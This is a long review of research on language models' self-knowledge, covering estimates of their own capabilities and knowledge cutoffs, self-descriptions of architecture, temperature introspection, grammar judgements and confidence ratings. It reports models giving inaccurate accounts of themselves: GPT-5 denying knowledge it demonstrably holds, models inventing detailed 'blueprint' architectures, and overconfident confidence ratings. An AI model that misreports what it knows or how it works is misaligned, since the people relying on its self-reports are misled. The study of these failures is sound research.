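The recent models' estimates of their own scores were too low. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, although they come from opposite ends of Anthropic's range. This would be expected if both were trained on much the same text and based their estimates on typical scores for the strong models described there, rather than on their own abilities.

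Variengien next gave the models free access to the web and a programming environment so that they could test themselves. The models barely changed their estimates. Most of the change came from their training cutoff rather than from self-tests. The models worked out roughly when their training text ended and concluded that they must be a model released after that date.

This reasoning is sound, and it is the clearest example here of a model working out its answer. It needs no introspection, since an outsider could quiz the model about recent events and draw the same conclusion. But if Shankar is right that the Claude models from Opus 4.7 to August 2026 share an end date, finding that date narrows the choice to those models without identifying which one is answering.

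According to Variengien, a model's picture of itself may come more from what others have written about earlier AI systems than from its own behaviour. These models have gone through millions of episodes of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever worked, but they seem to have no memory of solving those tasks.

Reinforcement learning makes a successful kind of action more likely next time, but nothing in the procedure requires the network to store the fact that it succeeded or how often. Even a model that stored a record of all its successes would need information about how other models do on the same tasks to place itself on Epoch's scale. Variengien presents the results as quick experiments, and they don't show whether the missing record or the missing comparison contributes more to the errors. One could separate the two by giving the models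 their competitors' published scores and asking only how many of a given set of problems they would solve themselves.

*Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?* examined a similar question and found errors in the opposite direction. Every model tested, including GPT-4.5 and several Claude Sonnet models, was overconfident about which tasks it could complete, though most were somewhat better than random at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't. The two results are compatible, because a model can mistake itself for a system from two years ago and still overestimate how well that system would do on a given task. The two studies also tested different generations of models.

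The studies agree that models make little use of evidence about their own performance, whether it is favorable or not. When the earlier models saw records of their own failures, most lowered their confidence only slightly.

### Where its knowledge ends

The date that Variengien's models used to place themselves is also a self-report, which one can check against the knowledge cutoff that developers publish, the date at which the training text stops. People rely on this published date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with finance, where researchers test a forecasting model by running it on past months and checking whether its forecasts would have been right. The test is worthless if the model already knows what happened, so a common safeguard is to ask the model what it knows.

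The benchmark that Qian and colleagues built contains 2,226 American facts dated between 1999 and 2026. They are monthly economic figures such as inflation, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. For each fact there are four separate prompts:

1. The model picks the right value from four candidates (three for rate decisions).
2. It is told to recall the value and picks from a longer list in which every candidate appears twice, once with "I know this value" and once with an admission that it is guessing.
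3. It is told to predict the value, again with a choice between already knowing the outcome and not knowing it.
4. It gets the same prediction task with an instruction to answer as if it were the end of the previous month.

Two controls keep chance accuracy near 27%. When measuring knowledge, Qian and colleagues leave out the 47% of numerical facts for which repeating last month's figure would have picked out the right candidate. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, so the researchers average the accuracies for rises, cuts and no change, which gives a model that always answers "unchanged" a score of only a third.

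The table gives the main results. The claims in the second column cover all 2,226 facts, but the accuracy figures cover only the 1,340 that remain after the controls, so a small difference between the first two columns means little.

| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct where it claims to know | Correct where it says it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
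| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |

Every model in the table was more accurate on the facts it claimed to know than on the others. This held when Qian and colleagues compared only facts from the same period, so the difference isn't only due to models disclaiming knowledge of recent events. GPT-5 nearly always gives the correct value when it claims to know it.

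GPT-5 denied knowing 46% of the controlled facts (roughly 510) from the period its knowledge covers, but it picked the right value for 75% of those. After correction for chance, its accuracy on them was about 0.66, and the corresponding figure for facts from after that period was 0.08. An investor who kept only the facts that GPT-5 denied knowing would still have a test with many answers the model already knew. Llama's denials were much more reliable, since its accuracy on those facts was close to chance. The small Qwen model made the opposite error, claiming to know most things but knowing few.

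It may be unfair to call GPT-5's denials false, because picking a number from a list of four is easier than producing it unaided. A person who says "I don't know what Intel closed at in January 2021" and then picks $55.51 from a list has not lied, and may only have found the figure faintly familiar. The results for different types of fact support this reading. The gap between what GPT-5 got right and what it claimed to know was widest for share prices, where it was right 59% of the time and claimed to know 5%, and small for rate decisions, which are easy to remember in words. GPT-5 may have a high threshold for saying "I know". Qian and colleagues acknowledge that free-form or probabilistic claims might give different results. The distinction doesn't help the investor, because even a faint memory of the answer spoils the test.

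Telling GPT-5 to answer as of an earlier date cut its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1%. Its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Qian and colleagues read this as a change in words without a change in knowledge, which is right, but it says little about whether GPT-5 can judge what it knows. The instruction asked it to answer as it would have on that date, and someone playing that part properly would deny knowing the outcome. (DeepSeek-V3.2 played it badly and claimed knowledge more often than before.)

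Qian and colleagues also used the benchmark to estimate when each model's knowledge ends. The rule takes the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020 and sets a threshold halfway between that and chance:

threshold = chance + ½ × (accuracy for 2015–2020 − chance)

A model with 67% accuracy on those years would have a threshold of 47%. Its knowledge ends with the last quarter in which its two-quarter average accuracy stays above that threshold. Qian and colleagues used a similar rule to find the quarter in which the model stops claiming to know things, then compared both quarters with the cutoff the model gives when asked directly and the cutoff its developer states.

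| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Cutoff it gives when asked | Developer's cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | None stated |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

In the last two rows, GPT-4o and Llama each gave their developer's date to the month. Llama's knowledge of these facts ended ten quarters earlier, so an estimate based on that knowledge should have been around 2021. Llama most likely repeated a date that its developer had trained into it or that a prompt supplied. That date is correct for the training data, but it would badly mislead anyone who used it to judge how far Llama's knowledge extends.

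The measured dates are less certain than the table suggests. With a lower threshold, the gap between the end of GPT-4o's knowledge and the end of its claims grew from one quarter to six, while Llama's stayed at six or seven. Share prices and inflation figures are also a narrow test, since a model may remember elections or films from a year whose exchange rates it cannot recall.

Shankar tested broader knowledge with eight-option multiple-choice questions about what happened on particular days, according to Wikipedia. GPT-5.4's result matched OpenAI's published cutoff. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, as it seemed to know nothing beyond what models with a January cutoff knew, although Anthropic gives its cutoff as May 2026. Accuracy fades gradually in these tests, partly because people keep writing about events for years, so the training text contains less about the last months before a cutoff.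 That would help explain why knowledge can run out before the official date, although ten quarters is a large gap to explain this way.

Shankar also asked models for today's date. Their answers tracked the measured end of their knowledge fairly well across models. This is better evidence that models infer their answers than Llama's perfect match is, since it is hard to see why a developer would train a model to give an outdated date as today's. Shankar had to leave out recent OpenAI models because OpenAI's API inserts the real date into every request.

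All the models in the main comparison by Qian and colleagues are at least a generation behind those of December 2026. It is not known whether GPT-6 denies as much as GPT-5 did.

### How it is built

A model's architecture is the design of its network, including how many layers it has and how information passes between them. Companies keep the architecture of their best models secret, so people are tempted to believe a model's confident description of its own architecture and have no way to check it.

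Khadangi (2026), in *Another Blueprint in the Wall*, ran 60 sessions, ten with each of six model types from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Every session used the same three prompts, which relied on a social framing to press the model to be open. Each prompt asked for more technical detail than the last, and the final one requested a complete diagram.

The designs were similar across sessions and companies. Most had an internal workspace that persists during reasoning, a way to use more computation on harder problems, a structured memory, specialist modules, a checking step and a mechanism for deciding when to stop. One or two in every ten sessions produced much more detailed designs that read like internal engineering documents. One design from GPT-6 Astra specified 128 working slots, four repeating blocks and a limit of 32 rounds.

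This agreement is weak evidence of a leak, because the first prompt asked each model about both the limits of its present design and the design it would have liked to have, and most of the answers were wishes. Only the remarks about present limits are strictly self-reports. Khadangi had no access to the real architectures and says the experiments can't authenticate any of the claims.

The agreement also has a simpler explanation. Khadangi traces many of the components to published research, including methods for reusing the same layer repeatedly and for adding long-term memory. Models trained on the same papers and given the same request for an improved design will tend to combine the same ideas, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

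When Khadangi removed part of the social framing and kept the request, the designs varied much more and the common pattern disappeared. This shows that the agreement depended on the prompt, whereas a network's real layout doesn't depend on who is asking. It doesn't prove that the remarks about present limits were invented, because the wish list could legitimately change with its audience. The answers also grew more detailed even though the second and third prompts told the model nothing new about itself. Many began with a caution that the model had no access to its internals, then gave exact dimensions over several pages. Khadangi calls the result "blueprint confabulation".

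Open-weight models would allow a real test, because their developers publish the whole network, but Khadangi used none. Even with these models, a right answer could come from the model's name or its training data. Llama 3.3 70B has 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and its name includes that figure. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 685 billion and uses 37 billion at a time. A later model from the same company could have learned those figures from its training data and guessed that its own were similar. A stronger test would change the network itself, for instance by removing a few layers from a copy, and then ask both the original and the copy how many layers they have. If they gave the same number, the answer would not depend on the network being described.

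Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, did the reverse, keeping the network fixed and changing what surrounds the question. The paper tested the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Eight open models of up to nine billion parameters produced more disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and fewer phrases such as "I feel" with the template than without it. In three of the models, Maczan also found a direction in the activations that controls the disclaimers. Adding this direction restored them without the template, while adding a random direction of the same size had little effect. "I'm just an AI" is true with or without the template, but how readily a model says it depends on the format of the conversation.

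The same distinction matters for tests that score many kinds of self-knowledge at once. *Me, Myself, and AI* (2024) introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset, with more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Some concern facts about language models and their circumstances, which a developer can teach a model during training. Others require a model to predict its own behaviour or recognise its own writing. In one item published by the Stanford AIMS Lab, Claude Instant 1.2 matched two texts to the wrong authors, on a task where a blind guess is right half the time.

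A model can raise its total score on such a test just by learning more facts about AI systems, so each category needs its own score. Even within the factual category, higher scores have become harder to interpret since 2024, because newer models were trained on far more text about language models than the models first tested on the dataset. Their training data may also include some of the dataset's questions.

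## Its sampling temperature and its word probabilities

A developer can train a model to give its own name, and text about earlier models may help it guess how many layers it has. A model can't learn its temperature in either way, because whoever sends a request can choose a different temperature each time. If a model reports its temperature correctly more often than chance, it must have found the information during the conversation. The probabilities a model gives to possible next words also differ for every text, and anyone running an open model can calculate them exactly. Researchers have used both temperature and these probabilities as ground truth.

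### What the temperature does

Before each new word, the network gives every candidate a score. (Strictly, the candidates are tokens, but whole words make the example easier.) The sampler turns the scores into probabilities with a standard formula, which *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) gives for a temperature T and a score z for each candidate:

probability of word i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

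Dividing by the sum over all the candidates makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose three candidates have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the top word gets 7.39 / 11.11, or 67%. Halving the temperature doubles every score before the exponentials are taken, which widens the gaps between the scores, while doubling the temperature narrows them.

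| Temperature | Word with score 2 | Word with score 1 | Word with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

*On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) explains that temperature changes only how the software draws from the probabilities, not what the model has learned. The same word stays the most likely at every temperature. A setting of zero would mean dividing by zero, so the software takes the most likely word each time.

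The sampler applies the temperature after the network has scored the possible next words, so the network's computation for the first word of a reply does not depend on the temperature. From the second word on, the network processes words that the temperature helped to choose. Unless the prompt states the temperature, those words are the only evidence of it in the network's input.

### How much a text gives away

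The sampled words can be good evidence of the temperature. Suppose a reader knows the three scores above and wants to tell a temperature of 0.5 from one of 2. The top word has an 87% chance of being drawn at 0.5 and a 51% chance at 2, so drawing it favours the lower temperature by a factor of only 1.7. Drawing the bottom word favours the higher temperature by a factor of nearly 12. The factors multiply from word to word, so ten top words in a row would favour the lower temperature by more than 200 to one.

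*Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026) uses this reasoning to find the temperature at which a given language model would have been most likely to produce a text. The method also works on human writing. Measured with Qwen3 14B, most of the popular text collections tested came out close to 1, with jokes at 1.1 and Python code at 0.9. Human writers have no temperature setting, so for their text the estimate only reflects how improbable the text is under Qwen. Style shifts the estimate by about 0.1, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 2.

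A model should be well placed to estimate the temperature at which its own sentence was sampled. Its network scored every candidate word at every position, so it could in principle detect whether the sampler kept choosing unlikely ones. Another model would have to rely on its own scores, which are a less accurate guide. If models use this advantage, they should estimate the temperature of their own sentences more accurately than other models can.

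The text gives no clue to the temperature when a model strongly prefers one word at each step. With scores of 10, 1 and 0, the top word still gets 98% of the probability at a temperature of 2, so the text looks much the same at any setting. Comșa and Shanahan used Gemini 1.0 Pro for their temperature examples because its output varied more across the temperature range than that of the newer Gemini 1.5 Pro.

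### The poem and the temperature

Comșa and Shanahan contrast the temperature example with Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem about elephants, which they attribute to mimicry rather than introspection. They do consider a charitable reading, in which "thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" might correspond to activations that represent elephants. They also note that the rhymes in the opening lines did influence the later ones.

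Their additional samples support mimicry as the explanation. Two poems from Gemini 1.0 open with the same two lines as the one from Gemini 1.5 Pro, apart from the spelling of "grey", and one of the accounts that follow again ends with reading the poem aloud several times. A stock story about writing poems easily explains why two versions of the model share this impossible step, which would be odd if the accounts recorded what happened during writing.

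People have no sampling temperature, so a model can't reuse a human description of one. Comșa and Shanahan needed three attempts to get a useful answer about it. When they asked Gemini to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually denied having one, and sometimes it took the question to be about body temperature. They then told it that it was a language model with a temperature and asked whether the setting was high or low. At 0.5 it correctly answered that the setting was relatively low, but at 1.5 it rambled and gave no estimate.

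In the third version, Gemini had to write a short sentence about elephants, reflect on its temperature based on that sentence, and finish with HIGH or LOW. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called the sentence simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH.

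Comșa and Shanahan accept these two answers as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature influenced the answers through the sentence. They add that a model that reasons privately before replying could write and assess such a sentence without the user seeing it.

They did not try to measure how often such answers are right. Eight of the ten additional replies they published at the high setting ended in HIGH, but they included the two failures deliberately, so 80% isn't an accuracy figure. In some of the replies, the reasoning also looks weaker than in the main examples. In one, Gemini described its garbled sentence as specific, understandable and objective and then answered HIGH, although that kind of description had led it to answer LOW elsewhere.

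Temperature can also affect the answer even if the model ignores its sentence, because the sampler draws the final HIGH or LOW at the same temperature as everything else. By the formula, a model that ignores its sentence and always scores LOW two points above HIGH would answer HIGH 2% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 27% of the time at 2. On an even mix of the two settings, it would be right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a model that always gives the same answer. The reflection before the verdict probably determines most real answers, which would make the effect smaller. An experimenter can remove the effect by having the model judge a finished sentence at a temperature of zero.

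### Factual and crazy sentences

Song and colleagues replied in August 2025. They suspected that the models were judging how creative a sentence sounded, so they varied the style and the subject independently of the temperature. They changed the elephant prompt to ask for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (fish-like creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*).

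They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. They ran each of the nine prompts three times at each temperature, which gave 567 replies per model. All four models nearly always answered HIGH after writing a crazy sentence and LOW after writing a factual one, whatever the temperature. The subject of the sentence mattered less, although three of the four models answered HIGH more often for an imaginary creature than for elephants.

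The models treated silliness as a sign of randomness, even though the prompt had asked for a silly sentence. A silly sentence is a likely response to that request, so it is weak evidence about the temperature. A reader who knew the model's word probabilities for that prompt would even take a crazy sentence as evidence of a low temperature if it was full of the crazy words the model rated most probable.

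Such a model is nevertheless right about half the time. Take 100 trials, divided evenly between factual and crazy prompts and between low and high settings:

| | Factual prompt, answer LOW | Crazy prompt, answer HIGH |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 25 right | 25 wrong |
| High temperature | 25 wrong | 25 right |

Someone who tried only the top left and bottom right cells would see a perfect score. Comșa and Shanahan's two featured examples, a dull sentence at a low temperature and a wild one at a high temperature, look just like those cells, but their prompt left the style open, so the temperature could produce it.

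Ordinary use would also inflate the model's apparent accuracy, because people tend to raise the temperature when they want something inventive. If 80% of crazy requests came with a high setting and 80% of factual ones with a low setting, a model that guessed the temperature from the request alone would be right 80% of the time. The guessing baseline would then also be 80%, so the model's corrected score would be zero.

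By prescribing a style, Song and colleagues partly blocked the only way the temperature could affect the text visibly. The sentences with no prescribed style are a better test of Comșa and Shanahan's claim, but the accuracy figures from the second experiment pool them with the rest. The result shows how easily a prompt can mislead the models, but the pooled figures could hide a weak signal in the sentences with no prescribed style.

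### Judging itself and judging others

To illustrate the problem, Zakharova describes a person who writes a paragraph about elephants and then has to tell from the text alone whether they felt anxious or confident while writing it. They may well get it right, but they could do the same with a stranger's paragraph. Zakharova suggests testing whether models judge their own output better than other models' output.

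In their second experiment, Song and colleagues made this comparison. They took the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and of 1.5 or above, which leaves out the ambiguous middle and makes the guessing baseline 50%. They then compared the accuracy of three kinds of judgement:

1. The model's own verdict, given in the same reply as the sentence.
2. The verdict of the same model when it saw the sentence later, with a description of the request but no indication that the sentence was its own.
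3. The verdict of a different model given the same information.

The judging model ran at a temperature of zero for the second and third kinds. Models did no better than chance, whether they were reflecting on their own sentence or judging one they were given, and they were no more accurate about themselves than about other models.

A model that judged sentences by its own word scores would have had an advantage with those it had written, even without knowing that they were its own. Song and colleagues found no such advantage when comparing the second and third kinds. Mikhaylovskiy's method can extract a temperature from text using these scores, so the models either had too little text or did not use the scores their networks had computed. A single short sentence from a model with strong preferences may contain almost no evidence of its temperature. Applying Mikhaylovskiy's method to the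 same sentences would test this. If it also scored 50%, the models would have had no usable evidence.

### What it says about grammar and what it would write

Earlier in 2025, Song, Mahowald and Hu made a stricter comparison of this kind in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Linguists often study a person's unconscious knowledge of grammar by asking whether a sentence sounds acceptable. Some do the same with language models, which assumes that a model's answer reflects the knowledge it uses when it writes. Researchers can check this assumption with an open model because they can read off the probability it gives to any sentence.

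The test used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". For each pair, the researchers calculated two preferences:

preference in probability = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

preference in answers = log P(answer choosing sentence 1) − log P(answer choosing sentence 2)

The second comes from asking the model to reply with "1" or "2". It uses the probabilities of the two replies instead of a single sampled reply, so it detects even a slight preference. Averaging over both orders of the sentences removes any bias toward the first option. The researchers used eight wordings of the question, from "Which sentence is grammatically correct?" to "Which sentence are you, as a large language model, more likely to produce?"

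They tested 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. All scored above chance on grammar by both methods. Models below 70 billion parameters did better when judged by their probabilities, and the larger ones did better when asked.

However, the two methods often favoured different sentences, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only about 0.25. Like the corrected scores used for accuracy, kappa is measured against a baseline, in this case the agreement expected by chance. For example, two unrelated methods that are each right 85% of the time will agree on about 75% of pairs because both are usually right. With a kappa of 0.25, they would agree on about 81%.

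To test whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities in particular, the researchers correlated each model's answers with the probabilities of every model in the set, including its own. They focused on the 294 pairs, out of 1,048, on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. None of the correlations exceeded 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

On these pairs, a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than those of unrelated models, by about 0.03. Similarity could explain this gap without self-knowledge, because models with similar training have similar probabilities, and every model is most similar to itself. A fair comparison therefore needs a nearly identical model. The OLMo models make this possible because their developers trained the same model several times on the same data in different orders. The table, calculated from the regression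 results for the OLMo models, includes a second experiment in which the models chose between two words to complete a text.

| Material | Match with other OLMo models | Match with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, disputed pairs | 0.145 | 0.134 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | 0.363 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 0.354 | 0.361 |
| Recent news | 0.395 | 0.398 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | 0.161 |
| Random words | 0.180 | 0.188 |

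None of the differences is statistically significant, and the largest in a model's own favour is 0.008. Across all 21 models, once the analysis allowed for similarity, a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected.

The nonsense and random words guard against answers that are right for the wrong reason. Asked whether Van Gogh proposed "marriage" or "fielder", a model will choose "marriage", which its probabilities also favor. Both reflect ordinary English, so their agreement isn't evidence of self-knowledge. A string of random words has no correct ending, so a model would have to draw on its own probabilities to match them. Even there, the models' answers matched their own probabilities no better than those of closely related models.

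Most of the questions, though, are about English, and only a few are about what the model itself would write. A model that uses a textbook rule to answer "Which sentence is grammatically correct?" has not misreported its probabilities, because the question was not about them. This is less of a concern because agreement was low across the different wordings, but the main comparison averages over all of them.

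Later work suggests that language models contain better information about grammar than their answers reveal. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), probes trained on activations classified sentences more accurately than the models did when asked, for every model and dataset tested. The comparison favored the probes, because they were trained on examples while the models saw only a few in their prompt. Some of the smallest models may not have been able to learn from those few at all.

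### How the definitions apply

A correct answer about temperature fails even the lightweight definition unless the temperature helped cause it. Suppose a model writes a factual sentence at 0.3 and answers LOW. If it would have given the same answer at 1.8, as the four models nearly always did, the answer came from the prompt and not the temperature. Song and colleagues allow that the elephant procedure may satisfy the lightweight definition, but their own results make that doubtful for the models they tested. Comșa and Shanahan's two Gemini examples fit the definition better. The imaginary model that answers without using its sentence, and answers HIGH more often at higher temperatures only because the sampler is more random, also fits it better. Its correct answers are partly an effect of the temperature, although nobody would call them self-knowledge.

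The temperature reports clearly fail to show privileged access, since other models did just as well. Even outperforming those models would not have established it. As *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out, Song and colleagues require an advantage over any outside process that takes as little computation, not just over a few particular models. An outsider with a copy of the network could run Mikhaylovskiy's method, for instance.

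Lindsey's internality criterion excludes the temperature reports. The grammar results are harder to classify because the same training produces both the model's probabilities and its answers about grammar, so the two can agree without either causing the other. Lindsey accepts that the evidence shows no awareness of the model's own processing. The grammar study finds only similarity, but Lindsey concludes from the wider research that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, because they have access to the concepts they have learned.

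The main difference between these readings is which models count as outsiders. If a near-twin does just as well, the access is not unique to one model, which is what matters for the grammar study. But the public has no near-twin of a commercial model such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone who wants to predict what it will write may still do better by asking it than by asking any other available model, even if the advantage comes only from similarity.

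### Newer and larger models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the temperature test on newer models. *In-Context Neurofeedback*, from September 2026, still relies on the 2025 results, and *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October, still cites the 2025 grammar study. Part of the reason may be that some models don't let experimenters control the temperature. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) identifies 33 models that reject or ignore the setting. An experimenter will notice a rejection, but if the model ignores the setting, they may believe it is running at a temperature of 2 and mark a correct answer of LOW as wrong.

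The grammar study included models of up to 405 billion parameters, and a separate analysis of those with at least 70 billion found no self-advantage either. The study could not include closed models because most companies don't release the probabilities it needs, and it leaves open whether larger closed models would do better.

Other researchers have also required that an outsider be unable to work out the answer from the text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* tests control instead of reporting. Two Llama and two Qwen models had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score. They were not told that the score came from a probe on their activations. Because the sentence was fixed, only a change inside the network could raise the score. On sentences from film reviews, the probe's reading rose over the turns, but it also rose when the score rewarded a lower reading and when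 the score was random, so the rise alone was not evidence of control. Across all the models and datasets, the effects were small and inconsistent.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) asked eight open models whether someone had altered their computation, and compared their answers with those of an observer that saw only the text. None of the models did better than chance, although their activations contained the information needed to answer correctly.

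The main evidence on the other side comes from Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*. They asked models, including Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, to predict features of their own output without writing out any reasoning. In one task, a model had to name a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of the reply it would give to a prompt. Accuracy ranged from 38% to 60%. Across all tasks, models predicted their own output better than other models predicted it, a difference that would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Unlike the models in some earlier work, these had not been specially trained to predict themselves.

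This is a real self-advantage, but unlike the grammar study, the comparison does not separate self-knowledge from similarity. Each model was compared mostly with models from other families, and never with a nearly identical model trained on the same data. The ban on written reasoning also does not rule out self-simulation, which a network can do internally.

Naphade and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning, what it would decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its eventual decisions than the choices it made when it answered the dilemma straight away. The model may have known something about its later decisions, but a more careful reading of the dilemma could also have brought its predictions closer to them. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, the researchers found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention over more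 of the text, which they suggest leads to a more careful reading. Asking the model to predict what a different, equally careful reader would decide might distinguish between the two explanations.

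## Numerical ratings of its own confidence and inner states

An experimenter can check a model's report of its temperature against the value they set, but nobody can look up the right number when a model answers a question and says it is 95% sure. The same problem applies to ratings of inner states. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell (2026) asked small open models to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were from 0 to 9.

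To check a model's rating of its own confidence or inner state, a researcher has to choose something measurable that the rating should match. Researchers usually compare confidence ratings with how often the model is right, measured over many answers. They can also use the probability the network assigns to its answer, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice test. A rating that matches this probability describes the network correctly even if B is wrong. Happiness and stress have no right answer outside the model, so researchers train a probe to estimate the state from the model's activations and compare the rating with that estimate. The probe is only an approximation, because someone had to decide which activations count as happy.

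### Calibration

Stated confidence is calibrated if the model is right as often as its ratings imply. Of the answers it gives at 90% confidence, nine in ten should be correct, and of those it gives at 60%, six in ten. To measure how far a model falls short, researchers sort its answers into groups with similar ratings and average the gaps:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between accuracy and average confidence)

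Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them at 90% confidence and 40 at 70%. If it gets 48 of the first group right (80%) and 28 of the second (70%), its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure how well the ratings separate correct answers from wrong ones. The standard measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Giving every answer the same rating scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

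A model could do well on either measure without introspection, by basing its confidence rating on how hard the question looks. For example, a question about medieval tax law looks harder than one about the capital of France.

### What models do with a scale from 0 to 100

In the best-known early result, from 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed, in Martorell's summary, that models can largely identify which questions they can answer. Later studies found that much of this information is lost when a model has to express it as a number. The ratings bunched at the high end and matched the model's own answer probabilities only weakly to moderately.

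The bunching persists in more recent models. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. After each answer, the model had to state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. No model used more than 28 of the 101 numbers, and each model's three most frequent numbers made up at least 78% of its ratings.

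The last column of the table is a rough baseline calculated from the averages. It shows the calibration error a model would have had if it had always stated its most frequent number.

| Model | Accuracy | Favourite rating | Calibration error | Error with the favourite every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 95 (42% of answers) | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76% | 90 (36%) | 0.11 | 0.14 |
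| Qwen3-235B | 79% | 95 (51%) | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 72% | 90 (39%) | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 100 (68%) | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-30B | 68% | 100 (56%) | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Every model did better than it would have by always giving the confidence rating it used most often, though for Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B the improvement was only about 0.03. All of them would have done better still by always stating their true average accuracy, but that requires a correct estimate of their overall ability, which models also tend to get wrong.

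The models' favourite ratings overstate their accuracy by more than the harmless rounding that people also do, such as saying 95 instead of 93. GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the answers it rated at 95, and Gemini was right on 79% of those it rated at 100. Gemini was right 78% of the time overall, so a user learned almost nothing from a rating of 100.

Dai and Wang nevertheless report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini and 0.88 for GPT-5.2, and conclude that the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Gemini's AUROC is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If 68% of its answers share the top rating and those are barely more accurate than the rest, its AUROC could be at most about 0.57. The published figures are averages over three sets of questions, which could explain a small discrepancy but hardly one this large. The bunching of ratings is more certain, because measuring it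 only requires counting.

To find out why the models favour these numbers, Dai and Wang changed the scale. On a scale from 60 to 100, the ratings crowded more tightly near the top. On a scale from 3 to 38, which has few familiar reference points, most ratings were still multiples of five, and 21% of those from Qwen3-30B fell clearly outside the permitted range. Even a scale from 0 to 97 made the ratings slightly less informative for every model. These results suggest that when a model states its confidence, it is partly producing a number that commonly appears in such statements. A scale from 0 to 20 worked best for all the models, but the gains were modest.

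The ratings may still depend on something inside the network. Martorell cites work by Kumaran and colleagues (2026), who found that a model forms a representation of its confidence while it writes the answer and keeps it until someone asks. If so, a stated confidence can be based on that representation but less precise than it, because the model uses only a handful of numbers in its ratings.

### Do the activations contain a better estimate?

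If a model's confidence ratings are imprecise because information is lost when it states them, reading its activations directly should predict much better than the ratings which answers are right. Researchers test this by training a probe on the activations for answers already marked right or wrong, then testing it on new ones. Some describe a successful probe as evidence that models contain information they don't report.

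*Revealing economic facts* (2025) supports that description. A simple linear model trained on a language model's activations and a few dozen known values often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers did, particularly for less common statistics. This was true for language models from one billion to 70 billion parameters. The linear model had an advantage because its training included examples of realistic figures, which the language model wasn't given. But it also beat the written answers when it was trained on no values of the statistic being estimated, so that advantage doesn't fully explain the result.

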